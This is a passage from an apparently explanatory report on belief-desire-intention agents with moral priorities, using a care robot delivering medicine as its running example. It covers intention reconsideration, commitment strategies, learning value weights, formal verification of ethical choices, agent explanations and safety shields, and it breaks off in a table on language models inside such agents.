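Once the robot has broken a tie, it should normally keep to its choice. Suppose it is waiting with the hall light dimmed. It could switch to asking the neighbour, and then to waiting with the light on. Each plan is on a par with the one before it, so each switch seems permissible, but waiting with the light on is worse than waiting with it dimmed. Bratman's reasons for sticking to an intention apply here even though neither of the tied plans was better.

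## When should an agent drop an intention for a moral reason?

Keeping to a choice between two tied plans does little harm, but an agent can also be committed to a plan that has since become wrong. Suppose the care robot is on its way with the woman's pill when a pharmacist messages that the pill is dangerous in combination with a drug she started last night. The robot should stop. But if it reconsidered its decision at every step in case something like this had happened, it would lose the time and reliability that, on Bratman's account, make intentions worth having.

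Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the same tension in air traffic control, where the wind can change while a program is still working out the landing sequence. Under decision theory, the program would choose again after every change, while an ordinary computer program would run to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff reject both and have the agent reconsider only after potentially significant changes. Their approach assumes that the agent can recognise such changes instantly. That may be reasonable for a shift in the wind, but a morally significant change can be harder to spot. The pharmacist's message might contain only the names of two drugs, and the robot would have to work out that it concerns the delivery.

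### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

A commitment strategy specifies when an agent gives up an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three:

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved it |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it can |
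| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal |

For an intention to bring about φ, the single-minded strategy is the axiom

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))).

Here ◇φ means that φ will be true at some point and U means "until". "Inevitable" means in every possible future and "optional" means in at least one. The formula for an open-minded agent replaces the last BEL with GOAL, and the formula for a blind agent omits the last condition.

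A blind robot delivers the dangerous pill. A single-minded robot does too, because the warning doesn't make the delivery impossible, as losing the pill down a drain would. An open-minded robot stops if the warning removes its goal of delivering the pill, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a side effect the agent foresees need not be one of its goals, so the robot can believe that the pill will harm the woman and still have the goal of delivering it.

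A programmer might try to fix this by adding a second goal, that she never comes to harm, but this fails in a single-minded robot. The logic requires that in every world the agent believes possible, some choice of actions fits all its goals. If the robot believes that delivering the pill always harms her, no choice fits both goals, so it has to give one up. Under the single-minded axiom, the robot must keep the goal of delivering the pill for as long as it believes it can, so it has to give up the goal of keeping her from harm.

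Putting the value into the intention itself works better. If the robot intends to deliver the pill without harming her, it concludes from the warning that it can't, and even a single-minded robot stops. But this covers only the harms the programmer thought to include.

Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot could give up the delivery altogether. But once it had settled on ringing the bell, it would keep to the bell even after learning that the woman had a migraine, although here the moral objection is only to the means. (BOID's "stable" and "open-minded" types are a different matter, since they concern whether intentions outrank obligations and desires when these conflict.)

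### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its intentions is partly a practical question, and researchers have tested it in a simulation called the Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

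Wooldridge's lecture slides on practical reasoning summarise the results. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering, but cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when an intention was doomed and took up new opportunities. Slow planning makes caution less worthwhile, since the world has more time to change during each reconsideration.

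*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned more for filling a hole with a tile of the same shape. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of them. In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes complete every task whatever its strategy, and in the fastest, both agents did badly.

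Commitment helped most when the world changed at an intermediate rate. Pollack explains this by two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. An agent that stops to think has less time left to act, which favours commitment, but an agent that ignores new options misses more of the few tasks it could have completed, which favours caution. Caution never did better than commitment, contrary to the slides' summary. But Pollack's strategy includes the filter override from the 1988 design, so even a strongly committed agent can still consider some new options.

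These experiments show that constant reconsideration noticeably slows an agent's work, and a care robot slowed in this way would deliver medicine late. They don't show how often an agent should reconsider for moral reasons, because the score measures only success at the tasks. If the agent ran somebody over on the way to a hole, its score would stay the same. An agent that misses a hole also loses only that hole's points and can make them up elsewhere, whereas a care robot's high average over many deliveries would not make up for one fatal dose.

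*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes an agent that decides while running whether to reconsider its intentions. On each pass through its control loop, the agent updates its beliefs and then calls a function, `reconsider`. The function estimates how much deliberation would improve the agent's next action, subtracts the value lost to the time it takes, and returns "true" if deliberating is worth more than acting. In the Tileworld, this agent did better than agents with fixed policies.

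Whether the robot checks for a moral reason to stop depends on what its estimate of the benefit includes. Suppose a check causes a delay scored at 1 point and has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a reason to stop. If stopping only avoids a wasted trip, scored at 10 points, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the robot carries on. If stopping also prevents harm scored at 500 points, the expected benefit is at least 0.01 × 500 = 5, and the robot checks. If the estimate includes only the wasted trip, the robot could deliver the pill even with the pharmacist's warning already among its beliefs, because it updates its beliefs whether or not it deliberates.

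### When a threatened value becomes a goal

Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo (2013), in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, propose a BDI agent that monitors its values directly. Each value has a set of violation conditions, and if the agent believes that one of them holds, the value is "at stake". The agent can then adopt a moral goal of re-establishing it. (Unlike the decaying value states of the meal robot, a value here is either at stake or not.)

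In one example, Max, from the animated film *Mary and Max*, is walking in Central Park when a robber attacks an old lady for her necklace. This puts honesty at stake, so Max acquires the goal of re-establishing it, and he stops the robber. Under the three commitment strategies, he would drop his intention to walk only if he had finished the walk, could not continue it or no longer wanted to. Here he may still want to walk, but he interrupts it because the new goal matters more.

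To choose between goals and plans, the agent anticipates four emotions. It expects joy from achieving its own goals, distress from making other goals of its own unachievable, pride from re-establishing a value and self-reproach from putting one at stake. The utility of a plan is joy plus pride, minus distress and self-reproach. All four have the same multiplier, so the formula simplifies to

u = (P / E) × (goals achieved + values re-established − goals lost − values put at stake),

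where P is the plan's probability of success and E is the effort it takes. Each goal counts by its importance. Each value counts by *r* + *d*, where *r* is its importance to the agent and *d* is how far society shares it, both from −1 to 1.

In the main example, Max wants a chocolate that belongs to Mary. He can steal it, which violates honesty, or ask her for it, which may not work. Battaglino and colleagues give no numbers, so this report assumes that honesty has *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5, which add up to 1.1. It also assumes that stealing succeeds with probability 0.9 and asking with probability 0.3, and that both take an effort of 1.

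| Importance of the chocolate | Utility of stealing | Utility of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 × (0.8 − 1.1) = −0.27 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Asks |
| 2 | 0.9 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.81 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 | Steals |

Battaglino and colleagues intended the result in the second row because they want to simulate how people reason about values, including someone who steals despite a strong sense of honesty because he anticipates the taste. That suits a character in a story, but a care robot built this way could do wrong whenever one of its desires was strong enough.

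If Max does steal the chocolate, he feels self-reproach, and honesty is at stake. He can then adopt the goal of restoring it, perhaps by confessing to Mary. A care robot could use the same mechanism to act on what it owes someone after setting a value aside.

Battaglino and colleagues write that Max will give up the chocolate if honesty matters more to him and stealing is the only way to get it. But their algorithm starts from the lowest possible utility and accepts any plan with a higher one, so Max would steal even though that plan's utility is −0.27. This is one of several details a programmer would have to correct, and adding a plan of doing nothing, with a utility of 0, solves it.

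The probability of success also multiplies the self-reproach, so a clumsy theft with a 10 per cent chance of success scores 0.1 × (0.8 − 1.1) = −0.03, better than the competent one. The agent should weight the violation by the probability that it occurs, whether or not Max gets the chocolate. The terms *r* and *d* can also cancel out. A robot that valued privacy fully (1), in a society that rejected it completely (−1), would expect no self-reproach for reading the woman's letters.

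Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested the model, so there is no evidence that its emotions resemble human ones or improve an agent's choices.

### When should the care robot check its values?

The robot could check its values at every step, only when something threatens a value it monitors, or only when a plan ends. To compare these policies, suppose the delivery takes eight one-minute steps and is due within ten minutes. A full check of the robot's values takes half a minute, and testing a violation condition takes almost no time. The pharmacist's warning arrives after the third step, and the robot hands over the pill in the eighth.

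| When the robot checks | Delivery time on an ordinary morning | If the programmer foresaw this kind of warning | If nobody foresaw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 12 minutes | Stops in time | Stops if the check recognises the harm |
| When something threatens a monitored value | 8 minutes | Stops in time | Delivers the pill |
| When the plan ends | 8 minutes | Delivers the pill | Delivers the pill |

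Checking at every step makes the medicine two minutes late every day. Checking only at the end is fast, but the robot discovers the danger after the woman has the pill. Monitoring is fast and safe as long as the violation conditions cover the case. If the only condition is that the nurse cancels the dose, a message from a pharmacist about two drugs won't trigger it.

Programmers could write better conditions by using maintenance goals. De Silva and colleagues explain that such a goal can have a guard condition, which becomes true shortly before the desired state fails, giving the agent time to prevent the failure. A programmer could treat the woman's safety as a maintenance goal and use "there is a new drug on her record" as the guard, instead of waiting for signs that she is ill. A broad guard like this catches dangers that nobody listed individually but also causes more false alarms.

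The robot could combine monitoring with one full check just before any step it can't undo. Here, it would check at the bedroom door, before waking her or handing over the pill. The delivery would take eight and a half minutes, and the robot would have a chance to catch both kinds of warning. It might walk to the bedroom unnecessarily, but that does no harm. The robot can wait until the plan ends to consider minor values, such as tidiness.

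Frequent checks can also make the robot switch back and forth between plans. Suppose it scores delivering the pill at 6.0 and letting the woman sleep at between 5.8 and 6.2, depending on how soundly she seems to be sleeping. If it compares the two at every step, it could turn round in the corridor several times and still be carrying the pill at nine. To prevent this, the programmer can require an alternative to beat the current plan by a margin, such as 0.5. The robot will then sometimes stick with a slightly worse plan. But if the pharmacist's warning lowers the score for delivering to 1, the robot will stop, because the difference is far larger than the margin.

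### Acting on an uncertain warning

A warning may also be false. Suppose 1 delivery in 1,000 would be dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones but gives false alarms on 2 per cent of the safe ones. Over 10,000 deliveries, a robot that dropped its intention at every alarm would withhold about 10 dangerous doses and 200 safe ones.

The robot would do better to suspend the delivery while it finds out more. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) adds a mechanism for this to a BDI architecture. The robot could keep the intention but take no further steps, ring the nurse, and resume if the alarm turns out to be false. If the dose can safely wait an hour, most false alarms will then require only a phone call. If it can't wait, the robot has to compare the danger of giving the pill with the danger of withholding it.

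A pause also gives the robot some protection against manipulation. Otherwise, a visitor could stop any delivery by claiming that the pill was poisonous.

### Stopping halfway

Giving up a plan can do more harm than finishing it. Suppose the robot is helping the woman from her bed to a chair when she tells it to stop. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to stop, but if the robot let go while she was half standing, she would fall.

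Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, let the programmer attach an abort-method to each plan, which specifies what the agent does when it drops the plan. An agent can decide to abort through its own deliberation or at another agent's request. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues later combined aborting, suspending and resuming in one formal account, which they demonstrated on a document workflow.

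How the robot should stop moving the woman to the chair depends on how far it has got. If she is still sitting on the bed, it can let go at once. If she is half standing, it should lower her back onto the bed, and if she is already above the chair, it should finish the move. Since each plan has its own abort-method, the programmer can divide the move into three smaller plans and write an abort-method for each.

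Some platforms restrict what an agent can do at this point. In JAM, for example, a failed plan can call a clean-up procedure, but de Silva and colleagues report that the procedure can't contain subgoals and that other intentions can't interrupt it. The protection from interruption is useful when the robot is holding somebody up, but the ban on subgoals is a problem if the robot first has to choose between several ways of lowering her.

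When the pharmacist's warning arrives, the robot is carrying a dangerous pill. If it simply dropped the intention and went to its charger, it might leave the pill where the woman could find it. The abort-method should make the robot lock the pill in the dispenser and tell the nurse that the woman has not had her dose. If the woman's daughter went to work early because the robot was handling the medicine, the robot should tell her too.

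## How can we tell that an agent has the right priorities and follows them?

A robot that locks away a dangerous pill and tells the nurse has behaved well once. Before anyone leaves it alone with the woman, they need to know whether it has the right priorities and whether it follows them. A robot can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the woman cares more about her sleep than about getting her vitamins on time. One robot ranks the two as she does but wakes her with the bell anyway because of a programming mistake. Another wakes her because it correctly follows a ranking that puts punctuality first, so there is no faulty code to find.

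### Measuring what people value

Shalom Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values have similar aims, while opposite ones tend to conflict. Self-direction, which includes independence, lies opposite security and conformity. Benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, lie opposite power and achievement.

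The evidence for the circle comes from surveys in which people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, or how much they resemble somebody who holds it. Researchers then plot the values so that those with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. They have done this in more than 80 countries and usually find roughly the same circle, although neighbouring values sometimes merge or change places.

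Some people rate nearly everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose two residents of a care home both rate self-direction at 5 out of 6, but the first averages 5.5 over all ten values and the second averages 3. Self-direction is then half a point below the first resident's average and two points above the second's. A robot that used the raw ratings would treat the two residents alike.

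The circle describes how ratings vary across many people. One person could still care deeply about two opposing values, so the circle only weakly supports the rule in Cranefield and colleagues' model of the meal robot that opposing values can't both be important at once. A survey is also too general to settle what the robot should do at eight in the morning. A high score for self-direction suggests that the woman wants to make her own decisions, but it doesn't show whether she would consider a soft voice at the bedside to be interference.

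### From a value to a requirement

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes how designers can turn a general value into something they can build and test. They first translate the value into norms, by which he means goals and constraints as well as rules, and then translate each norm into design requirements. In his example of housing for laying hens, animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per bird.

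For the care robot, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy |
| Norm | Don't wake a resident against her wishes unless a delay would endanger her |
| Design requirement | Until she gets up, keep noise at her pillow below 35 decibels unless a dose is about to become overdue |

Designers can also read the chain upwards by asking what each requirement is for. The 35-decibel limit is meant to keep the robot from waking her, which in turn serves her autonomy. If she wakes at 30 decibels, the robot can meet the requirement and still break the norm, and an engineer who tested only the noise level would not notice.

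No step in the chain is a logical deduction. Another designer might start from autonomy and require the robot to ask her each evening whether it may wake her. That requirement would permit a loud bell if she agreed to it. The first requirement would let the robot make all her other decisions for her, as long as it did so quietly. Writing the chain down helps mainly because a nurse or relative can then object to a particular step.

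### Learning priorities from choices

Surveys and design meetings take a lot of people's time. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn priorities from examples instead. Their program first learns what each value means in a given setting (its "grounding"), and then how much weight each person gives it.

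Their running example is a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is slower and the driver values efficiency more than sustainability. Someone who saw only this choice might wrongly conclude that the driver puts sustainability first.

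To learn the grounding, the program needs to know how much better one route is than another. Suppose it learned that the city route scores −1.6 for sustainability instead of −2.0. It would still rank the highway as more sustainable, but the city route's total would rise to −5.2 and it would predict the wrong choice. So for each value, experts compare pairs of routes and give a number *y* between 0 and 1:

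*y* = e<sup>A(τ)</sup> / (e<sup>A(τ)</sup> + e<sup>A(τ′)</sup>),

where A(τ) is how well route τ serves the value. A *y* of 0.5 means that the routes are equally good. For the sustainability of the highway compared with the city route, *y* is about 0.69. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers.

Few people can state such a number directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having people rate each route on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and letting the program calculate *y*. But this brings back the problem of common units. The proof that learned scores can replace the true ones requires learning to stretch or shrink every value by the same factor. Learning won't do this if people use the whole scale for comfort but only the top half for health.

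To learn a person's weights, the program watches what that person does:

1. It tries out some weights and works out how an agent with those weights would behave.
2. It compares how often that agent would take each action in each situation with how often the person does.
3. It adjusts the weights and repeats until the two match.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents whose weights they knew. They then took 1,000 random pairs of action sequences and checked how often the learned scores ranked a pair the same way as the true scores.

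| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose among five actions in a burning building | Choose a route through part of Shanghai |
| Size | 400 states | 714 road segments |
| Values | Professionalism, proximity (saving lives at all costs) | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| Comparisons for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Agreement with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
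| Agreement with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

These figures are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. In the second stage, the program had access to each simulated agent's exact policy, whereas it would have to estimate a real person's policy from a limited number of observations. The number of comparisons is also a problem, because 10,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each would take an expert about 83 hours for a single value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a related method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on real sequences of actions.

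High agreement doesn't show that the values are right either. They write that evacuating a building is less professional when the firefighter knows little about it. But in their reward formula, the professionalism of evacuating occupants is

1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge,

where knowledge is 0 if it is poor and 1 if it is good. Knowing the building therefore makes evacuation slightly less professional, which is the reverse of what they intended. A program that learned this rule perfectly would score 100 per cent.

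### Different weights, same behaviour

In Roadworld, the program sometimes predicted the routes correctly with the wrong weights. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that save time in this network tend to save fuel too, so a driver who cares only about time chooses much the same routes as one who also cares about fuel.

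The mistake matters if the driver later faces a choice where time and fuel come apart. Suppose two new roads are equally comfortable:

| Road | Sustainability | Efficiency | Total with true weights | Total with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −2 | −1 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Economical | −1 | −1.2 | −0.80 | −0.68 |

The totals leave out comfort, since it is the same for both roads. The driver would take the fast road, but an assistant with the learned weights would choose the economical one.

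A care robot could make a similar mistake. If the woman always sends it away before nine, she may care about her comfort or about deciding for herself when to get up. The robot can't tell which from those mornings. To find out, it could ask her, or see whether she chooses, for example, an early start she has planned over a lie-in that somebody else has arranged for her.

The method also assumes that people choose mainly according to their values, with other motives only breaking ties. This is risky because if Watson's squash player did hit his opponent, a program watching him would conclude that he valued the injury. The woman may leave her pills in the box because she forgets them, and a robot that learned from this would give her health too little weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only agents that choose by their values, and suggest letting the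 weights depend on the context. The woman might then put sleep first on most days, but not on the morning of a hospital appointment.

### Whose values count?

So far the robot has tried to learn one person's priorities. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets out a research programme that also covers groups. A value-aware system should learn people's values, act in line with them and explain behaviour in terms of them. When people differ, the system can either combine their value systems into one or help them agree through argument and negotiation.

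People may disagree about what a value means as well as how important it is. Osman notes that economists measure income inequality in many ways, including the Gini index and the Palma ratio. In a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors read patient cases and mark whether a treatment promotes or demotes beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm will then search for the formulas that best fit their answers. This should produce a usable definition of autonomy, but it will be the doctors' definition, and patients might mark the same cases differently.

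In another project, Osman and colleagues are developing simulations to train firefighters. Fire departments in different places have different values, and recruits arrive with their own. The training is meant to bring the recruits' values closer to their department's, so here it is the people who adapt.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe a group as in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values. If they don't fit, the organisation can revise its norms, or the members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them. Ajmeri and colleagues want agents to look for signs of a poor fit, such as repeated violations or complaints. A single violation may be just noise, and high compliance doesn't prove a good fit, since people may obey a norm only because they fear punishment.

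The paper reports no experiments but sets out problems for research, including how to measure how well an agent's priorities fit a whole group without overlooking minorities. Suppose nine of a care home's ten residents give autonomy a weight of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. The average is (9 × 0.2 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.26. A robot that used this average for every resident would be nearly right for nine of them and badly wrong for the other.

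To decide whether to wake a resident, the robot can use that resident's own priorities instead of an average, within limits that a clinician sets for dangerous delays. The residents need a joint decision only about things they share, such as when the robot may vacuum the corridor, and even then a vote or a discussion may be fairer than an average. The care company's interest in quick rounds should not affect what counts as the woman's autonomy.

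Encouraging people to reflect on their values is also risky when the system's goals depend on the outcome. If the woman keeps objecting to the eight o'clock round, the easiest way for the system to restore equilibrium might be to persuade her that punctuality matters. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism. In a care home, it would be safer to review the timetable before asking her to reconsider her values.

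Even an accurate record of everybody's values may not be enough. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee that a system will behave correctly. They discuss a smart home that would not evacuate its residents. This might happen if, for example, residents were asked about ordinary evenings and ranked privacy and quiet above everything else, without thinking about fires. The home would then have good evidence for priorities that nobody would endorse during a fire.

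### Proving that a program follows its ranking

Once people have settled on a ranking, engineers can check whether the program follows it. Testing the robot on a hundred mornings could miss a fault. Suppose the robot makes its decision over four cycles, and in each cycle three facts may be true or false. There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations per cycle and 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 possible sequences, so a hundred tests would cover at most 2.4 per cent of them.

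Model checking uses a program to search every possible run of the agent for one that violates a stated property. If the program finds such a run, the engineers can see exactly how the fault arises. Otherwise, they have proved that the property holds in the model. BDI programs suit this method because they store beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so a property can mention them.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to ETHAN, a BDI system for controlling unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows the Rules of the Air. It uses ethical reasoning only when its ordinary plans don't cover the situation, and its ethical principles are designed to protect human life even if that means breaking the rules. For example, the rules require two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, but if the other aircraft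 turns left, obeying the rule could cause a collision.

ETHAN ranks plans by the principles they violate. Suppose an aircraft is running out of fuel and can reach three landing sites. The principles, from most to least serious, are not to endanger people, not to damage property and not to break the Rules of the Air.

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Don't endanger people |
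| Field with power lines | Don't damage property |
| Empty road | Don't break the Rules of the Air |

The agent chooses the road, because that violates only the least serious principle. If the road is blocked, it chooses the power lines. If it can reach only the field with people in it, it lands there.

An engineer therefore can't require that the agent never violate a principle. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a prototype and a more useful property. When the agent does behave unethically, it does so because it has no more ethical option. We can write this as

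□(DO(*p*) → ¬∃*q* (BEL(available(*q*)) ∧ *q* ≻ *p*)),

where □ means "at every point in every run" and *q* ≻ *p* means that plan *q* is ethically better than plan *p*. In words, whenever the agent carries out a plan, it doesn't believe that a better one is available.

This is a strong result about the program's choices because it rules out even faults that appear only under a rare combination of beliefs. An ordinary BDI interpreter that took the first applicable plan in the file would fail the check if its plans were in the wrong order.

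### What the proof takes for granted

The formula refers to the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the aircraft's camera misses a cyclist on the road, the agent will believe that the road is empty and land there, and it will still have satisfied the property. In slides on verifying autonomous systems, Fisher says that checking a rational agent verifies only what the system "tries to do" and why, not what it does. The model also has to replace the real sensors and engines with something simpler, such as a list of the beliefs that might arrive next. If that list leaves out a combination that can occur in flight, the model checker won't examine it.

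The proof also depends on the labels that link each plan to the principles it violates. If nobody has recorded that landing near power lines could cut power to a hospital, ETHAN will treat it as ordinary property damage.

The check also depends on the ranking. Suppose a programmer enters the three principles in reverse, so that breaking the Rules of the Air becomes worse than endangering people. The aircraft would land in the field with people in it rather than on the empty road. It would still pass the check, because the ranking defines which plan is better.

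To catch this mistake, engineers need a second property that doesn't refer to the ranking, such as "the agent never lands among people if it believes it can reach an empty road", which the reversed program would violate. But somebody has to think of each such property, which is as much an ethical task as an engineering one. Dennis and Fisher call for a more systematic way to do this.

Similar limits apply to a separate ethical governor, a component that checks an agent's options and removes the worst ones. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, discuss a governor that first predicts the likely outcomes of each action and then applies a set of safety and ethical rules. Engineers can verify the rules apart from the rest of the robot, which makes the job smaller. But if the governor predicts that the soft voice won't wake the woman, correct rules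 will let the robot use it. (Agents built on language models need other kinds of test, because nobody can search all their possible runs in this way.)

### Asking the agent why

A nurse who can't read a proof can still ask the robot why it did something. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues let BDI agents answer with beliefs, desires and "valuings". The last term comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their behaviour partly by saying what they like or dislike about an action or its outcome.

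The example is Jo, an academic who visits another university and wants coffee. He cares most about quality, then about price, then about distance.

| Source | Quality | Cost | Available if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Bad | Free | Jo can get a staff card |
| Ann's office | Good | Free | Ann is in |
| Shop | Very good | High | Jo has money |

Suppose Jo goes to the shop. To explain this choice, the program goes back to the point in the goal-plan tree where the three options branch and gives three kinds of reason:

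1. What made the chosen option possible: he had money.
2. What ruled out other options: Ann was not in her office.
3. Why he preferred the chosen option to any that remained: the shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's.

The program can add the goal Jo was pursuing, any plan that had already failed, and what an action was preparing for. For instance, he paid so that he could get the coffee.

Winikoff and colleagues first tested such explanations on 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person read about Jo making one of the three choices, then ranked five explanations of it. The two best explanations were the one that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that made a specific comparison between the options. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and beliefs, did worse. The bare statement that this was the best coffee available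 also did worse, except among people who had read that Jo went to the shop, for whom it was a good explanation. In two of the three groups, people preferred valuings with beliefs to valuings alone.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report a second study. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that had just bought them a bus ticket, although they usually walked or cycled home. They rated and ranked five explanations made up of different elements:

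| Element | Change in the odds that people prefer an explanation containing it |
|---|---|
| Valuing, such as the bus being quickest | About 11 times as high |
| Belief, such as no bicycle being available | 2.3 times as high |
| Desire, such as wanting the user to catch the bus | 1.7 times as high |
| Link, such as needing a ticket in order to travel | 0.3 times as high |

People liked the combination of valuings and beliefs best, even though it was longer than either alone. The result for links is less certain, because only one explanation contained a link and it was also the longest.

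Participants' trust in SAM correlated moderately with their general trust in technology (0.46, among 74 people). Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging because it leaves room for explanations to affect trust. But every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations increased trust. Neither study tested whether people could use an explanation to spot an agent with the wrong priorities.

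SAM's explanation suggests that users could sometimes tell when an agent has the wrong priorities. SAM explains that the bus is quickest and that it believes speed matters most to the user. A user who walks home for the exercise can see that this belief is wrong. If SAM had mentioned only the missing bicycle and the available money, the user would have had no reason to suspect a mistaken priority.

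An explanation can also be true but one-sided. In one example, Winikoff and colleagues make quality and price equally important to Jo. The program's explanation is that he prefers the shop because it has better quality and is closer, but it omits that the shop is the most expensive option. A nurse who wants to check the robot's priorities should therefore also ask what it gave up by making its choice.

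She may also want to know why the robot rang the bell instead of speaking softly. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* answers questions of this form for AgentSpeak programs, using a record of the run and the plans' triggers and context conditions. Here it might show that the robot had no belief that the woman was asleep, so the soft-voice plan was not applicable. The nurse would then know to look for a sensor problem before changing any priorities.

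### Stopping a violation as it happens

Engineers can also add a safety shield, which monitors an agent while it runs and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. Existing shields usually reject the unsafe action. The shields in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) instead suspend the intention that would break the rule and resume it when it is safe to do so. Ferrando and Cardoso build these shields into the reasoning cycle of AgentSpeak(L) and implement them in JaCaMo, a platform based on Jason. The shields also respond to what other agents do.

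Suppose a rule forbids the robot from vacuuming outside an open bedroom door while somebody is asleep. If another robot opens the door, the shield suspends the vacuuming until the door closes, and the robot then carries on where it left off. If the shield rejected the action instead, the robot might abandon the corridor or, through the usual recovery from failure, switch to a noisier machine.

Suspension works less well for duties with a deadline. A shield with a rule against waking the woman would delay even an urgent dose until she got up, just as the scheduler puts off conflicting goals. So the rule needs an exception for urgent doses, and the engineers must still decide which value comes first.

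### Four faults and four checks

To see how these checks work together, suppose all of them are in place and the care robot has one of four faults. The woman has told the robot's owners how she ranks sleep and punctuality. Engineers have proved that the robot always picks the best plan by its own ranking. The robot can explain its choices, and a shield keeps the bell from ringing while she is asleep.

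| Fault | Comparison with her ranking | Model checking | Explanation | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks punctuality above her sleep | Finds it | Misses it | Reveals it, if she asks | Stops the bell but not the soft voice |
| Nobody has recorded that the soft voice wakes her | Misses it | Misses it | Repeats the mistake | Misses it |
| It believes she is awake when she is asleep | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals the false belief | Misses it, if it uses the same belief |
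| The program picks the worse of two plans | Misses it | Finds it | May report a preference the robot didn't follow | Stops the bell but not other bad choices |

The explanation can mislead in the last row because, whenever an option was available and the robot didn't take it, the program reports that the robot preferred what it did. The choice may instead have been a mistake.

None of the four checks finds the second fault, because they all rely on the same incomplete description of the soft voice. Somebody has to find it by comparing the robot's records with what happens in the bedroom. If the woman wakes on nine of the ten mornings when the robot speaks softly, the programmer should correct the plan's label and repeat the model checking, because the earlier proof assumed that the soft voice never wakes anyone.

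## What happens when a language model does part of the reasoning?

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, might have caught the mistake about the soft voice, because it could predict that speaking at a bedside may wake the sleeper even if no programmer has recorded this. It might also recognise two drug names in a pharmacist's message as a reason to stop a delivery. But nobody has written down the steps that lead to these conclusions, so engineers can't inspect them as they would a plan or a ranking. How much this matters depends on which part of the reasoning the model takes over.

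### Where a model can fit

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that put machine learning into BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. Fifty of the papers used language models. The table gives the number of papers for six parts of an agent. (One paper can count in several rows.)

| Part of the agent | What a learned component could do for the care robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Recognise from a camera image that the woman is in bed | 8 |
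| Representing beliefs | Keep the nurse's notes as sentences and draw conclusions from them | 46 |
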